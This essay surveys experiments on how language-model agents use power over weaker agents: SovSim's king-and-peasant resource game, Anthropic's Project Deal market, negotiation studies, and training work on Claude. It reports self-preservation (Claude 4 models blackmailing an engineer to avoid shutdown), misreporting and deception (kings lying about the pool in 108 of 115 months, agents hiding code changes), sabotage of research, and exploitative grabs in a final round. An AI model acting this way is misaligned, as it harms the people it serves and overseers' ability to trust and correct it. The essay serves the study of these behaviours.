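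A GPT-5 boss kept the pool going on terms that favoured itself. It took about $30 a month, and the workers made room for this by taking about $9 each. That left roughly $63, enough for the pool to refill. The boss earned about 26 a month and each worker about 19, whereas four equals taking $15 each would have earned 20 each. When the same model was king, with no $30 limit, the pool lasted 3.8 months on average.

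### Why the kings lost too

GPT-5 did not gain from being king, as a clever predator would have. In its games with a king, all four agents together earned 185 on average, whereas each agent among equals earned about 231, so the king would have earned less than an equal even if it had kept everything. It probably earned only about 50, because the four agents earned nearly the same amounts. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini also did worse as kings than as equals. GPT-4o's kings, which held back, earned somewhere between 240 and 275, going by Borah's measure of equality, which is close to the 263 that each GPT-4o agent earned among equals.

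Some kings failed to look ahead. In one run, the peasants left $78, and a GPT-4o-mini king took $72, earning 25.5 and destroying the pool. If it had taken $18, it would have earned 21 and the pool would have been full again the next month. Taking $18 every month would have earned it 252 over the year, if the peasants had kept taking the same amounts.

In other runs, much of the damage came from peasants who left little because they expected the king to take whatever remained. One o3 peasant took the full $30 after reasoning that anything the peasants left would almost certainly go to the king. In 64 per cent of their decisions, GPT-5 peasants took more than an equal share of what the pool could sustain, compared with 8 per cent for GPT-5 workers under a boss. The king would have gained from a promise to hold back, but nobody could have enforced the promise. The same commitment problem can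 lead a declining state to attack a rising one.

In the first month of one run, a GPT-4o king took nothing. Its stated reason was to show commitment to preserving the pool. Each peasant took a moderate $12.

Little of the failure came from not knowing the rules. When Borah asked six models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that would earn more over several rounds, they chose correctly at least 92 per cent of the time, but they did not apply this knowledge when they played. The instructions may have contributed to the failure, because they gave the formula for a single month's earnings and, as printed in the paper, did not mention that the pool would collapse if it fell below $12.

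The words "king" and "peasant" might also have prompted the models to act out a familiar story. Borah therefore repeated the test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, labeling the agents with letters instead. GPT-4o still kept the pool going in every run, and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it almost at once.

### The last month

GPT-4o's restraint as king may not have come from concern for the weaker agents. Two people read samples of its reasoning and classed 90 per cent of them as aimed at the good of the group. But in the final month, when the pool no longer had to last, the king's take rose from about $15 to about $75, and it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". Taking $75 instead of $15 earned it 5 more and left each of the three peasants with 15 less.

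The king therefore held back in the earlier months mostly because doing so would let it take more from the pool later. In the final month, it would have lost very little by following an internalised norm against harming the peasants. The result doesn't prove that GPT-4o lacks such a norm, since the model may not apply it to taking play money from other copies of itself.

Borah also let kings announce the size of the pool before the peasants chose, without having to tell the truth. Kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 months across the six models, and GPT-4o did so every time. Most understated the pool, which encouraged the peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o kept the pool going in only three of its five runs under these rules, and Gemini-3.1-Flash, which had never lost it under an ordinary king, lost it every time. In one run, though, an o3 king announced $80 when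 the pool held $120 and then took nothing in the first month, reasoning that it would gain more by preserving the pool.

### People in the same position

Borah took the game from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment in which 280 students played for real money in anonymous groups of four. Each group played only once, so nobody had future income to protect, yet people playing as equals did not take everything they could. Adding a boss made no clear difference to how much people took from the common pool, but adding a king sharply reduced the group's earnings.

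On average, across the 19 groups with a king and a common pool, the peasants left about $70 in the pool and the king took about $48. By leaving the other $22, the king gave up a little under 2 in earnings and brought each peasant about 5.5. As in dictator games, people with complete power gave up a little for others.

In the final month of Borah's study, GPT-4o's kings took about $75, while human kings in the study by Cox and colleagues took about $48. The final month is a better comparison than the first because people played only once, and in the final month the payoffs were the same as theirs and nothing came afterwards. Borah uses the first month, when GPT-4o took $17.40, and reports that it was the closest to human kings, who took $18.16. But that human figure counts only what kings took beyond the $30 that any other player could take, so the full amount was about $48.

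Cox and colleagues also ran a version with the same possible payoffs in which the money began as private property. Each player had $10 and could put some of it into a fund that tripled it, and a king could then take from what the others had put in. Peasants behaved much as they did in the common-pool version, but kings took an average of only $0.63 of the others' contributions, compared with $18.16 beyond an ordinary player's limit in the common pool.

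Cox and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity. A peasant who puts her own money into the fund does the king a favor, while one who takes from a full pool leaves him less than he could have had. On this account, the king's restraint depended on how he saw the peasants' conduct as well as on how much he could take. Borah did not test the private-property version, so SovSim does not show whether models make the same distinction.

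### Stronger and weaker negotiators

In SovSim, the king and its three peasants are copies of one model, so the king is no more intelligent than the peasants and its power comes entirely from the rules. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a difference in capability instead. In December 2025, the company set up a week-long market in which 69 employees bought and sold their own belongings through versions of its model Claude. Claude interviewed each person about what to sell, what to buy and at what prices, then did all the bargaining without human intervention.

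Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted, and in it the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Opus got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, it obtained $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People whose agent was Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

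The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce.

The capability gap in this market therefore led to worse terms for the weaker side, without a quarrel or complaint. But the setting limited the damage, because agents could refuse any offer, nobody could take goods by force, and the participants were colleagues trading things they wanted to get rid of. The results also can't show that Opus treated Haiku differently from an equal, because it may have bargained the same way with everyone and met less resistance from Haiku.

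Capability does not always decide who gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew the demand for a product, the seller did not, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a price. Among OpenAI's models, the result resembled Project Deal's. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the gains from the deal, and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent.

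The pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, but as a seller it kept only 27 per cent of the gains against the other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48 per cent. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share ranged from 40 per cent for OpenAI's models to 70 per cent for Qwen. Each company's models seem to have bargaining habits that can affect the outcome more than a difference in ability does.

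More capable models were less likely to agree to contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group did so in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest group never. A weak negotiator may therefore need protection from its own mistakes as well as from a stronger opponent.

Some models hardly respond to bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house. The seller would accept anything above $225,000, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The researchers then varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its outside option was.

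When the instructions included details of the house and the local market, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000 and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. A weak seller could do well against such models, but only because they did not use their advantage. This does not show restraint, and a model that learned to recognise its advantage might start to use it. Shah and colleagues saw no improvement with better models, but they compared only small ones that newer systems have since surpassed.

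Telling a model that it has a higher rank has a much smaller effect than letting it take whatever it wants. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher. GPT-5 persuaded its partner in 18.2 per cent of conversations when it had the higher-status role and in 15.7 per cent when it had the lower one. Its partner also complied slightly more often with unsafe requests when they came from a superior (7.4 per cent compared with 5.2 per cent).

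### Whether trained-in norms would carry over

The norms that developers try hardest to instil mostly concern how a model treats people, and none of these games was designed to test them. In SovSim, the losers were other models. A model might take play money from a copy of itself and still refuse to harm a person, or the reverse. Restraint across a much larger power gap would depend on whether a norm learned in ordinary situations still guides a model in a situation unlike any in its training.

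In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller version of this problem at Anthropic. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes done serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the models could also use software tools. The researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often they still blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

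The team tried the most direct method, training a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a very similar temptation and did not give in. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Larger sets of these examples reduced it further, but training on examples so similar to the test did not improve the model's behaviour in a separate, broader audit.

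Training examples that looked much less like the test were more useful. In these, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice, so the AI had nothing to gain. A small set of such conversations improved the test results as much as a set of near-copies of the test 28 times its size, and also produced the best behaviour in the broader audit. In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behaved well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Such gains persisted through later training.

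The training carried over even though advising someone else not to cheat is quite different from passing up an advantage oneself. This is evidence that a norm can spread beyond the cases used to teach it. It also suggests that developers should teach models why they should spare the weak, as well as showing them examples of restraint.

Whether a model follows a norm can also depend on details that should not matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model partly stopped acting as the character its developers had trained and drew instead on what it had read about AIs in fiction. A model with great power might do the same, since fiction has many stories about powerful AIs, and most of them end badly for people.

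Anthropic later reported progress on the original blackmail tests, but a broader search of simulated workplaces found other misconduct, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program's code. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models can receive identical alignment training and end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. Two models that behave equally well in familiar situations might therefore treat a helpless party quite differently.

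The models in all these experiments are also less capable than the best models of late 2026. Greater ability could make a model better at seeing that a pool is worth preserving, which would have helped most of the SovSim kings, but it would not by itself give the model a reason to hold back in the final month. A test also cannot fully reproduce a position of unchecked power. Developers can describe such a position to a model, but they can still switch it off or retrain it afterwards, and the model may know this.
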